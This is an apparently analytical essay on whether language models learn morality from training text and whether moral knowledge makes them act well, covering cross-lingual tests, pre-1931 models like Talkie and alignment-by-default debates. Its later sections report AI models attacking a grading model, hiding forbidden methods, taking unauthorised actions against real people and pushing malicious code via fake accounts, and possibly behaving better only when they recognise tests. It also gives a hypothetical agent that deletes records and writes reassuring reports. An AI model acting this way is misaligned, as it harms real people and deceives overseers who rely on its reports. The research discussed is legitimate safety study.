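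Factual and moral knowledge differ importantly in how people correct errors. A clinical trial can show that bloodletting makes patients worse, and later books will report the result. No experiment could settle whether eating pork is wrong, although evidence about what pigs feel might change some people's minds. We should therefore be less confident that the training text will contain a correction when two moral views compete. This matters much less for acts that nearly every moral view condemns, such as torturing someone for fun.

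### Does the dispute about moral truth matter?

Few people doubt that there is a fact about where Dante was born, but philosophers disagree about whether moral claims are true in the same way. This disagreement doesn't change how a model learns either kind of claim, because the training loss doesn't depend on whether the claim is true.

In Ravfogel and colleagues' small network, the "true" answer is the one that appears most often with a given subject. They describe truth directions in larger models as tracking consistency with most of the training examples. So even a truth direction may represent what people generally say. We call it truth because we have other evidence that people are generally right about capital cities.

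### The argument from parity

These comparisons support an argument from parity, which asks for moral and factual learning to meet the same standard:

1. Text about medicine and history contains many errors, and training rewards a model for predicting them.
2. Models still answer many new questions in these subjects correctly, and we accept that they have learned some medicine and history.
3. Models learn about ethics by the same method from similarly flawed text, and they answer many clear-cut moral questions well.
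4. Anyone who accepts the second point but denies that models have learned any ethics therefore needs to identify a relevant difference.

The best reason to accept the argument is that much of ethics should be easier to learn from prediction than much of history. To know history, a model has to store thousands of unconnected names and dates, but a few considerations, such as harm, consent and fairness, help it judge a huge number of cases. The proposed differences between moral and factual knowledge are also matters of degree, and they are weakest in the clear-cut cases where models do best.

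The best reason to reject parity between moral and factual learning is that we can check medical knowledge against something other than medical opinion. We can test a model's drug recommendation by finding out whether patients recover, but we can compare its condemnation of a lie only with other moral judgements, however carefully considered. Parity therefore supports the claim that models learn what people judge to be right. To conclude that they learn what is right, we also need to assume that people's considered judgements are mostly correct.

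Like language models, children learn much of their morality from other people and can't check it with an experiment. Anyone who denies that models have moral knowledge for this reason alone would also have to doubt most human moral knowledge.

Philosophers who write about moral testimony raise a different objection. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Moral Testimony* (2014) compares two beliefs that someone might get from a colleague, that it is raining and that eating meat is wrong. "My colleague told me" is a good enough reason for the first belief, but we would want the person to explain the arguments for the second. On this view, a model could learn Dante's birthplace by repeating what it had read, but repeating moral verdicts would not give it moral understanding.

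That is a good objection to a model that has only memorised verdicts. However, training text also contains reasons, and a model that changes its answer when the reasons change has learned more than other people's verdicts. The tests of moral reasoning showed that models do this only some of the time. The objection also applies to parts of medicine, since we want a doctor to know why two drugs are dangerous together in order to treat an unusual patient.

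Another question is whether people can gain knowledge by trusting a model's statements. *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (Freiman, 2024) argues that machines that converse in ordinary language challenge theories of knowledge built around human speakers. This problem applies even to simple factual statements, such as that it is raining. On moral questions, a user who wants to understand the answer also needs to see the model's reasons and judge whether they are good.

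## Whose morality does the model learn?

If a model learns what people judge to be right, it matters which people wrote its training text. Averaging many people's judgments doesn't remove a prejudice they share. A model trained mainly on recent English web pages should therefore have the blind spots of the people who write them, and a model trained on other text should have different ones. Researchers have tested this by changing the language of the questions and, more directly, by training models only on old books and newspapers.

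### The same dilemmas in six languages

*One Model, Many Morals* compares the verdicts that 13 open models, with 2 to 70 billion parameters, gave in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The models had to reason step by step in the language of the question, then judge whether an action was permissible. On cases translated from English, the English verdicts differed from the Spanish ones 18 per cent of the time and from the Chinese ones 21 per cent.

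English has an obvious advantage on tests that English speakers wrote, such as ETHICS. The researchers therefore added a Chinese test, CMoralEval, and a test called UniMoral, whose cases and judgements come separately from speakers of each language. They scored the models with weighted F1. For each possible verdict, precision P is the share of the model's uses of it that match people's, and recall R is the share of people's uses that the model matches. Then:

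F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The final score averages F1 over the verdicts, giving more weight to common ones. On UniMoral, the models scored:

| English | Spanish | Chinese | Russian | Arabic | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.32 |

The models' Hindi answers match Hindi speakers less closely than their English answers match English speakers. This suggests that the models have one morality, which fits English speakers best, rather than picking up each community's morality along with its language.

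The models may also be worse at Hindi. A score of 0.32 is very low for a choice between two options. If each option is right half the time, a model that always picks the same one has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1 for that option. This gives an F1 of 0.67 for that option and zero for the other, for an average of 0.33. The Hindi result could therefore come from models that kept repeating one answer or gave no readable answer. CMoralEval has a similar problem. Russian had the highest score of any language, 0.51, which is about what guessing would score if the verdicts were evenly balanced.

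One case from ETHICS also looks more like confusion than cultural difference. The narrator has stopped exercising with a trainer because she is taking a break after overworking herself. In Chinese, English, Russian and Spanish, the model accepted this as a reasonable explanation. In Arabic, it called the decision unreasonable because the trainer could no longer train effectively, which doesn't reflect a distinctively Arab moral view. In Hindi, it gave no usable verdict.

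The models' reasons varied less than their verdicts. The researchers had another model sort the explanations of Qwen3.5-27B, the best performer, by ethical theory. Utilitarianism was the most prominent theory in every language except Hindi, where duty-based ethics was. A further test gives little support for attributing this difference to South Asian traditions of duty. The researchers checked whether the moral values of UniMoral's human annotators predicted the models' choices, and found no significant link in Arabic, Chinese or Hindi. With only 194 cases per language, though, they could easily have missed a moderate link.

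From 180 explanations and their other results, the researchers drew up five kinds of error, which they call FAULT:

| Kind of error | What changes with the language | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Framework misfits | The ethical theory behind the answer | Duties in Hindi, outcomes in the other languages |
| Asymmetric judgements | The verdict on the same case | The trainer's break |
| Uneven reasoning | The emphasis on different steps | 70% of Spanish explanations spell out a decision, but only 47% of Hindi ones |
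| Loss of moral signals | The amount of moral vocabulary | Arabic and Russian explanations use less of it towards the end |
| Tilted values | How moral concerns relate to the verdict | Words about fairness go with approval in English and disapproval in Spanish |

When a model judges the same case differently in different languages, it is clearly making an error only if the right answer doesn't depend on the community. Explaining a judgement differently is not clearly an error, because an explanation that appeals to duty in Hindi and one that appeals to outcomes in English may both be sound.

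### Tracing answers to the training text

OLMo-2-32B's answers had few word-for-word matches in its training text. Across 26,382 English answers, about 3.1 per cent of the tokens matched. The share ranged from 1.8 per cent in Hindi to 3.9 per cent in Russian.

The sources of the matches differed more. The web crawl that dominated the matches for English answers also supplied 72 to 78 per cent of the matched documents for Arabic, Hindi and Spanish ones, but only about 51 per cent for Chinese and 18 per cent for Russian. Most matched web pages were in the same language as the answer. Few of the most frequent ones were classics of moral thought:

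- For English, they included a management textbook's chapter on ethical decisions, an online debate about utilitarianism and an American pastor's blog.
- For Chinese, they included an essay-writing service's page about executives' self-interest and articles on the video game industry.
- For Arabic, they were mostly political blogs about the Middle East, written in English.

Tracing can show whether a model reproduces long passages, and OLMo-2 mostly didn't. It can't detect a paraphrase, or an argument that the model learned in English and repeated in Russian. *One Model, Many Morals* acknowledges that tracing also can't show that a document influenced a verdict. Some matches were phrases from the question or the required answer format.

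Two of the findings are weaker evidence against copying than they seem. Only about 1 per cent of the matched tokens were in the part of the answer that gave the decision, but that part was a single digit, so it could hardly match anything. Correct and incorrect answers had the same overlap, about 3.1 per cent, but the researchers capped the density of matched phrases at 0.05, which may have kept both figures low and close together. A model could still have memorised the verdict on a familiar case and explained it in new words.

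The study concludes that similar moral reasoning emerges from different training text in different languages. But it measured the similarity in Qwen's explanations and traced the training sources of OLMo-2's explanations. OLMo-2 was trained mostly on English text, so it may have learned its moral views from that text and only the wording of its Russian answers from Russian pages. Ruis and colleagues' method of estimating the influence of training documents would help test this.

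### GPT-3's American accent

Most of the models in such comparisons have had a lot of post-training, which could push them towards American values. Johnson et al. (2026), in *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, avoided most of this problem by studying a 2021 version of GPT-3's base model. They asked it to summarise laws, political speeches and philosophical works from different cultures. A good summary keeps the values of the original, so any change in those values is evidence about the model.

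The model presented Australia's firearms policy as a threat to liberty. It turned Angela Merkel's appeal for humanitarian treatment of migrants into a case for immigration control, and Simone de Beauvoir's feminist criticism into dating advice that assumed men and women have fixed natures.

We would expect this from a system that continues a text in the most common way. Americans write a lot about gun control, often in terms of liberty, so a document about guns makes an argument about liberty more probable, even if the document is Australian. The model may have been able to express the Australian position when continuing an Australian politician's speech, but the request for a summary didn't specify whose perspective to write from.

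Documents from the United Nations and UNESCO kept their values better. Johnson et al. suggest that wording designed to win agreement between countries resists this kind of drift. Alternatively, people may quote such documents so often that the model had learned their usual phrasing.

These are interpretations of individual outputs, so they are better evidence that drift happened than of how often it happened. GPT-3 was also a poor summariser by current standards, and turning philosophy into dating advice is partly a failure to stay in the genre. A weak model might do the same to any essay about men and women.

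### Models trained only on old text

Models trained only on text from before a given date provide a more direct test, because the corpus itself is different. The best studied is Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions from before 1931 (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026, *Introducing talkie*).

*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) compared Talkie's moral views with those of GPT-5.5. The researchers turned 12 questions from old opinion surveys into unfinished sentences, such as one about a married woman taking a paid job when her husband can support her. Each model completed every sentence 25 times with a verdict and a reason, and the researchers gave priority to its most frequent verdict.

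The models gave opposite answers to 10 of the 12 questions. Talkie answered that spanking a misbehaving child was justifiable because it "prevents him from doing worse". It also answered that interracial marriage was "unsuccessful" because racial differences were "hostile to harmony in marriage".

The questions exaggerate how far Talkie's morality differs from a modern model's. They covered contested subjects such as abortion, contraception and same-sex relations, and four came from a survey whose questions the researchers had ranked by how much public opinion on them had changed. None was about an ordinary theft or a betrayed secret, on which the two models might well agree.

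GPT-5.5 also differs from Talkie in size and post-training. It avoided taking a side in 94 of 300 early attempts, so the researchers had to force it to choose. A fairer comparison would use the "modern twin" that Levine and colleagues trained on web text, with the same architecture and amount of computing power as Talkie. If the twin chose the same side as GPT-5.5 on these questions, the difference in training text would be the most likely reason that Talkie chose differently.

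### How well do these models represent their period?

There are few ways to check whether Talkie's verdicts match the views of people in 1930. Yakura and colleagues compared its verdicts on eight of the questions with the earliest available polls, which date from 1936 to 1969. Five of the eight matched the majority opinion, and chance alone would give four.

Talkie also doesn't consistently answer as if it were 1930. The historian's essay *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* reports that when 100 copies were asked what year it was, the median answer was about 1860. When the historian asked 70 copies who they were, nearly all described themselves as men, often living in London, with jobs such as physician or journalist. These are roughly the people who published English text in the nineteenth century. A factory worker or a servant of the time might have had quite different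 views on work, property and obedience.

Libraries narrow the sample further. The model in *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) was trained on text that came almost entirely, at nearly 98 per cent, from one digitised collection of Harvard library books. *History LLMs* (Göttlich, Loibner and Voth) discusses the same concern about archives, where which texts survive, which are digitised and which languages dominate all affect what a model can learn. It still reports that models trained only on text from before a cutoff reproduce a period's moral judgements more reliably than modern models prompted to answer as if from an earlier date.

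Later text can also leak into such models. Talkie can describe Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and some details of the Second World War. For most of the 12 questions, though, leaked text would probably make Talkie's answers more modern, so the leak can't easily explain why they differ so much from GPT-5.5's.

Post-training is a more serious source of modern influence. Levine and colleagues trained the chat version of Talkie on material such as etiquette manuals and cookbooks, then used a Claude model's ratings to improve its replies. They accept that this inevitably made it less true to its period. *Time Machine Experiments* is inconsistent about whether its version of Talkie was instruction-tuned. Luo and colleagues reduced the problem in their model by building sample answers almost entirely from words in pre-1913 passages, but they tested its knowledge of language and history, not its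 moral views.

Models trained on other languages show the same dependence on their sources, though the evidence is more limited. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on Polish text from before 1918. Given a period phrase meaning "The Jewish question in Galicia", a model with 107 million parameters wrote about a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness, a stock figure of the period's antisemitism. A model with 349 million parameters continued the phrase in the style of a demographic study, with invented, contradictory population figures. Given a neutral opening about news from Warsaw, the larger model wrote a birth notice.

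The larger model's answer is more worrying because it presents the prejudice as respectable scholarship. But the opening phrase made a prejudiced answer very likely, and each answer is a single sample. The samples show that the models learned the prejudice, not how often it would affect their judgement of an ordinary case.

*Lüshi-1840* (2026) reports that a Classical Chinese model reproduces its sources' offensive views on gender, ethnicity and social hierarchy. A model's prejudices therefore don't have to be Western.

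### One culture's average, or its arguments too?

One response to this evidence is that a model learns the average opinion of the people who publish most and shouldn't present it as everyone's morality. Johnson et al. want evaluations that describe whose values dominate a model's answers and when, instead of measuring every answer against one standard. *One Model, Many Morals* recommends tests written by native speakers and more attention to the cultures represented in training text. It also cites a 2026 study by Russo and colleagues, which found that models express a narrower range of moral values than people do. A model may therefore underrepresent minority views even within one culture.

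More varied text would help a model describe what different communities think. It wouldn't necessarily improve the model's own judgement, since every culture has some bad norms and a broader average includes more of them. Talkie's opinion of interracial marriage is wrong, but not because it comes from one time and place.

A more hopeful view is that a culture's writing also contains the arguments its members use to criticise it. English text published before 1931 includes abolitionists' pamphlets and suffragists' speeches as well as the prejudices they opposed. A model trained on this text could learn the principle that people are equal, the excuses for ignoring it, and the objections to those excuses.

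Talkie seems to have learned at least the principle of equality. In Yakura and colleagues' experiment, participants who chatted with it noticed that it endorsed equality in general but not for particular groups. Base models trained on modern text were inconsistent in a milder way, affirming a human right for some groups but not for others. Reformers have often started from the same gap between what their society professed and how it treated people.

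However, Talkie didn't close the gap by itself. A prompt or later training might bring out the critics' arguments, but this is uncertain. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found no evidence that prompting leading modern models to write as people from the past gave convincing results, although their training text includes many old books. So a model trained on a group's writing can't necessarily represent that group when prompted.

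Someone also has to decide which critics deserve attention. In the 1920s, eugenicists presented themselves as reformers too and published widely in respectable journals. A model that favoured criticism over common opinion might have adopted their views along with the suffragists'.

Historical models could help test the hopeful view. Researchers could show Talkie its own statements about equality, ask it to apply them to women or a racial minority, and see whether its verdicts changed. They could also run Internal Coherence Maximization on its base model, using moral claims from the period and no human labels. If the most coherent labels extended equality to the groups that most writers excluded, the arguments for reform would have some influence without modern guidance. If the labels kept the exclusions, a model would need help from outside its training text to correct a prejudice shared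 by most of the people who wrote that text.

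## Does knowing what is right make a model act on it?

A model could learn the best moral arguments in its training text and still ignore them when it acts. The agent in the bus company's lost-property office, which deleted the record of a wallet to save money, might well condemn the same conduct in a story. Researchers who worry about powerful AI systems have argued for years over whether a system that has learned human values from data will tend to act on them, or whether getting it to do so is the harder problem.

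### Wentworth's 10 per cent

John Wentworth, in *Alignment By Default* (2020), estimated a chance of about 10 per cent that ordinary deep learning would produce an AI system that pursues human values without any special method to make it do so.

Wentworth's argument starts with an extreme case, a simulation of every molecule in a group of people. The simulation could predict everything they did, so it would contain everything there is to know about their values. But nobody could use it to direct an AI system, because nothing in it marks which patterns of molecules are the values. Wentworth concludes that pointing to values inside a model is harder than learning a model that contains them.

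Real neural networks can't track every molecule, so they need summaries. Many networks trained only to predict have a single neuron or direction that responds to trees. Wentworth thinks this is because "tree" is a natural abstraction, a concept that keeps only the information about a thing that is relevant far away from it, leaving out details such as the exact position of each molecule in the bark. He expects "human" to be a natural abstraction too, and values to be part of it, much as branching patterns are part of the concept of a tree. He gave a 70 per cent chance that a broad class of predictive systems, including neural networks, would develop a simple internal representation of human values.

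Further training then has to make the system use that representation, and any ratings people supply are only a proxy for what they value. Suppose managers rate the lost-property agent's weekly reports. The agent can earn good ratings by returning wallets to their owners, but slightly better ones by working out what pleases the managers and writing a reassuring report whenever a wallet goes missing. Wentworth hopes the ratings will be accurate enough to train the system towards human values but too noisy for it to learn that pleasing the managers earns more. He admits that there may be no level of noise that meets both conditions. He gave this step a 10 to 20 per cent chance if the first succeeds, which makes the chance of both 7 to 14 per cent. He roughly halved his estimate for the long term, because the system would have to help align its successors and nobody could be sure that it was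 aligned itself.

Later evidence mostly concerns the first step. Yu and colleagues found moral directions in base models, though these only modestly separated moral posts from others. That finding and the success of Internal Coherence Maximization are roughly what Wentworth would expect. He mostly doubted the second step, and better knowledge of human values doesn't remove that doubt. A model that understands people better also understands its raters better, which makes it easier to please them without doing what they want.

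### What GPT-4's answers showed

In 2023, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4's good answers to moral questions were a reason for optimism. He separated three problems:

1. getting an AI system to understand human values
2. specifying those values in a form people can use, so that they can find out which outcomes count as good
3. getting a system to pursue them.

Barnett accepted that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had never expected a very intelligent system to fail at the first problem. He argued that they had expected the second to be hard, and that GPT-4 had nearly solved it at the level of an ordinary person. Soares had illustrated the danger with Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which fills a cauldron until the room floods because its instructions left out everything else Mickey cared about. GPT-4 usually fills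 in these unstated limits correctly, and anyone can ask it whether a flooded room is a good outcome. Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, so his argument left the third problem open.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligent system to predict what people approve of. In his view, the hard task is getting values into a system's preferences, not into its predictions. A defender of this view compared consulting GPT-4 to dialling a random phone number and asking whoever answers what is good. That instruction is short, but nobody thinks it would make a superintelligent system safe. Another participant found the comparison unfair, because a person on the phone would be too slow and know too little to check every decision, while a language model could be part of the system that makes those decisions.

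Soares added that even the second problem was harder than Barnett supposed, because sensible answers to dilemmas don't identify goals that would stay good if a very powerful system pursued them as far as it could. He also thought most of the difficulty lay in getting such a system to pursue any chosen goal at all.

I think Barnett was right that a usable source of moral answers is worth having, regardless of what anyone had predicted. The lost-property agent's managers could have another model read its decisions and report the deleted record. But this helps only if the managers can trust the second model's reports, so the question of disposition applies to that model too.

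### Two meanings of "human values"

Part of this disagreement arose because "human values" can mean two things. It can mean what people say they value or would do in a given case. It can also mean what people would want if they knew more, reflected for longer and argued the matter through, which Yudkowsky calls "coherent extrapolated volition".

Talkie shows how much the values people state can differ from those they would hold after reflection. Its condemnation of interracial marriage may match what most English-speaking people of its period would have told a pollster, but many of them might have changed their minds after enough reflection. A model that predicts survey answers perfectly has learned only the stated values. To learn the values people would hold after reflection, it would need new moral ideas as well as familiar ones.

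Barnett's evidence concerns the first sense, as do nearly all tests of language models' moral judgement. He answered that this may be enough for an AI system with a limited task, such as curing a disease without harming patients, and that Yudkowsky himself had recommended building such systems before more ambitious ones.

Soares proposed a test that comes closer to the second sense. Researchers would train a model only on text from before 1990 and ask it what superintelligent machines should do. He did not expect the next generation of models to think of directing such machines towards what people would want on reflection. Passing the test would be evidence of original thinking about values, but the model could still fail to act on its answer.

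Another participant asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and does not have them. The question is fair, because Yudkowsky's distinction is useful only if we could observe a difference between the two cases. One reply argued that the difference is a matter of degree, and that current models already care about people's preferences to some extent, but not reliably. A reliably good system would have no competing aims, would extend its values correctly to new situations, and would not break down when it pursued a goal much more intensely than before. Researchers can test for each of these properties.

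### Law's default tendency

Law's essay for the Cosmos Institute has almost the same title as Wentworth's but reaches a more hopeful conclusion. He argues that a model trained on human text starts with a "normative prior", a rough sense of what people do, what counts as a reasonable answer, and how help and harm are related. He therefore thinks we should expect partial alignment by default. In his account, post-training makes some of the behaviour the model already knows more likely, so it does not have to create good behaviour from nothing.

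A formula that Shapira and colleagues use in their study of strategic games makes the idea of selection more precise. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. If p₀(y) is the original probability of a response y and r(y) is its reward, the best possible result of such training is:

new p(y) ∝ p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

A larger β means a stronger penalty. Suppose the untrained lost-property agent writes to a wallet's owner 20 per cent of the time and deletes the record the other 80 per cent. If writing earns a reward of 1, deleting earns 0 and β is 0.25, training multiplies the odds of writing by e⁴, or about 55, and the agent then writes to the owner 93 per cent of the time. If the original probability had been one in a million, the same training would have raised it to only about 0.005 per cent. (These figures are illustrative.)

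This supports Law's claim that pretraining makes post-training much easier. But the formula applies whatever the reward favours, so if the company rewards low costs, the same training makes the agent delete the record 99.5 per cent of the time. A model that has learned both kinds of conduct is easy to train towards either, as emergent misalignment also shows.

Law considers the objection that modelling norms is different from being subject to them. Being able to play a saint and a villain equally well doesn't make an actor a saint. He answers that a model trained on the full range of human moral life has absorbed the structure that makes post-training work. This explains why a model is easy to train to behave well, but it doesn't give the model any preference for behaving well. Law also claims that a model tends to behave well when nobody steers it elsewhere. If true, that would answer the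 objection, but it needs evidence from base models.

### Law's own tests

Law names two observations that would count against him, but neither would help decide between his view and Yudkowsky's. One would come from the test of prompt framing, which even a crude model of word frequencies can pass. The other would be that post-training could align an agent as readily as a language model even if the agent had never received any human language, demonstrations or rewards. Yudkowsky would not expect that either, since such an agent would have no way of learning what people want.

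Two of his other expectations are more useful. He predicts that alignment should deepen as models grow, with some of the improvement coming from richer pretraining without extra alignment work, and that good conduct should hold up fairly well in unfamiliar settings. Researchers could test the first prediction by comparing base models of different sizes. They can't test it by comparing finished assistants, because companies improve their post-training at the same time as they make the models larger.

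Law also argues that the failures of current models look human. Mythos, a model that Anthropic described in April 2026, attacked another model that was grading its work and in rare cases hid its use of a forbidden method. Law compares this to what people do when they are overworked and poorly supervised, and sees no sign of a coherent alien goal. He writes that models "inherit all of us", not only the best of us. But if models inherit cheating and bluffing as well as generosity, almost any conduct fits the theory. Human-like conduct isn't necessarily good, so a default towards it doesn't mean a model will do what it knows is right.

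### Predicting how people play games

Law's main evidence is a comparison of base and post-trained models. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) tested how well 120 pairs of models predicted 10,050 decisions people made in multi-round games. The players bargained over money, decided whether to trust a seller, negotiated a price, or played games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do worse if both betray than if neither does.

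For each decision, the researchers gave a model the rules and the history of play, then calculated the probability it gave to accepting:

p(accept) = p("accept") / [sum of p over all the permitted answers]

They counted a win for the model whose probabilities correlated better with what people did. They also compared the models on games played only once and on choices between lotteries.

| Setting | Wins for base models | Wins for post-trained models |
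|---|---|---|
| All games with several rounds | 213 | 22 |
| Bargaining, first round only | 32 | 61 |
| Bargaining, later rounds | 82 | 4 |
| Games played once | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

When both models in a pair received the same plain text, base models still won five times as often, so the prompt's format alone does not explain their advantage in the longer games. The post-trained versions predicted better in three of the settings, which suggests that post-training had not simply damaged the models. Shapira and colleagues think post-training makes models predict the conduct that people approve of. These predictions are less accurate once players have a history, because people bluff and retaliate.

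Law takes the result as a sign that pretraining preserves a wide range of human behaviour and post-training narrows it towards the part that follows norms. The study supports the idea that post-training selects from this range, but it offers little support for a default towards good conduct, because the behaviour that base models predicted so well included revenge. It also measured only predictions, and a model can predict forgiveness without being inclined to forgive.

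The word "normative" can also mean two things here, the textbook solution to a game or what most people would call decent behaviour. For games played once, Shapira and colleagues compared the models' predictions with the Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. The predictions of post-trained models were closer to it, with an average correlation of 0.41, against 0.28 for base models. But in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the equilibrium is for both players to betray each other, so a model can move towards the equilibrium without moving towards decent behaviour.

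### Good conduct before and after post-training

Refusing a harmful request is closer to conduct. *Base LLMs refuse too* compared three base models with chat versions and found that the base models refused 48 per cent of harmful requests on average, and the chat models 90 per cent. A response counted as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "As an AI".

Few people wrote the second phrase, "As an AI", before chatbots became common, so a base model that produces it may be imitating chatbot conversations in its training text. A comment on *Base LLMs refuse too* points out that the developers of Qwen2 included instruction data in its pretraining, as they had for earlier Qwen models. One of the three base models in the test was an earlier Qwen. Some of these refusals may therefore come indirectly from post-training. Researchers could rule this out by testing the base version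 of Talkie, since hardly any of its training text comes from after 1930.

Finished assistants behave very differently from one another, which suggests that later training matters. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) scored leading models on how they behaved in difficult scenarios. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 4.66 out of 5, and the worst scored 1.74 points lower. Models that did well on one kind of behaviour tended to do well on others, as we would expect if post-training selects a persona whose traits go together. Self-preservation was an exception, because models that scored higher on it tended to score lower overall.

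*Is Friendly AI an Attractor?* examined 22 models' self-reports and also found large differences between companies. It measured how far each model's stated preferences favoured aligned traits. The correlations were 0.62 to 0.72 for Anthropic's models and 0.037, or practically none, for Grok 4.1. The paper concludes that alignment is something developers aim for and that models don't drift into it by themselves.

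That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Law expects post-training to matter, so he could say that the companies selected different parts of the same inheritance. The models' descriptions of themselves are also weak evidence of what they would do. The differences do count against a more hopeful view, which *Is Friendly AI an Attractor?* attributes to Adrià Garriga-Alonso, that language models resist dishonesty and harm without explicit training. On the other side of that debate, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic argued that good behaviour can hide bad goals. Comparing how models behave in tests cannot rule that out.

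### When the harm is real

Some of the most direct evidence of how models act comes from accidents. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had access to the real internet and ran without the usual safeguards against hacking. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

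Claude models also broke into real systems in four incidents during another company's security tests. These incidents are weaker evidence of a bad disposition. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the testers had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access. A model that believed this would have had no reason to think it was harming anyone. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious, although probably few of those transcripts gave a model the same opportunity.

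Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor security and partly to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm for the sake of a narrow task. Motivated reasoning is especially relevant to this dispute because people who reason their way to a convenient conclusion usually know the rule and find grounds for an exception. More moral knowledge may only help them find better excuses.

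Newer models behaved better in AISI's test, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. Better training may have improved the models' conduct, or the models may have become better at recognising tests. If they have become better at recognising tests, their good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence that they will behave well elsewhere.

### Why METR thought the risk was low

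If researchers knew that language models were disposed to act well, they could rely on this when judging a model's safety. An outside review of Anthropic's safety argument suggests that they can't yet. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk that its models would tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" in February 2026 to "low" in August. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company did this because of security incidents.

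Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) first argues that its models are unlikely to be able to act covertly well. It then makes claims about their disposition, including that severe and widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic lists several limitations, including that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training, and thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment. They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed.

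This shows only that the published case for a good disposition did not persuade careful reviewers, not that the models are badly disposed. The review was also fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic removed nothing and that they did not change their conclusions. If the risk is low because the models' abilities are limited, it will be low only temporarily, because those abilities are growing. Disposition should improve along with them if Law is right, but there is no reason to expect that if Yudkowsky is right.

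### Observations that would favour each side

The dispute is easier to settle when each view makes a prediction about conduct:

| Test | If pretraining leaves a default towards good conduct | If knowing and caring come apart |
|---|---|---|
| Base models of several sizes act as agents after neutral prompts | Larger models act better | Larger models judge better, but their conduct follows the prompt |
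| Post-trained models work in unfamiliar settings | Their conduct stays close to their own verdicts | The gap between verdict and conduct widens |
| Models cannot tell that they are in a test | They act as they do in recognisable tests | They act worse |
| Post-training rewards a harmful shortcut | Models resist it longer than their original habits alone would explain | Models adopt it as readily as a harmless one |

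Existing results on the first test don't favour Law. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, the base model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action almost as often as it would have by chance, though it was small and may have understood the questions poorly. In Anthropic's coin experiment, only the post-trained version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the harmless request. This result fits the comparison with an actor, although the base model was predicting a user's message rather than choosing what to do.

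There is also evidence that moral knowledge can influence what post-trained models do. *Principled Under Pressure* found that models' choices moved closer to their own moral judgements when they reasoned about what was at stake. However, the effect depended on prompting the models to think about those judgements, and an agent occupied with a task may never do so.

Researchers could test this more directly by giving a model the same case twice, first as a story to judge and then as a job to do. In the lost-property office example, they could count how often a model condemns deleting the record and how often it deletes one itself. Running both versions on a series of base models and their post-trained counterparts would show whether the gap between judgment and action shrinks as models learn to predict text better, or only after developers reward them for actions like returning the wallet.
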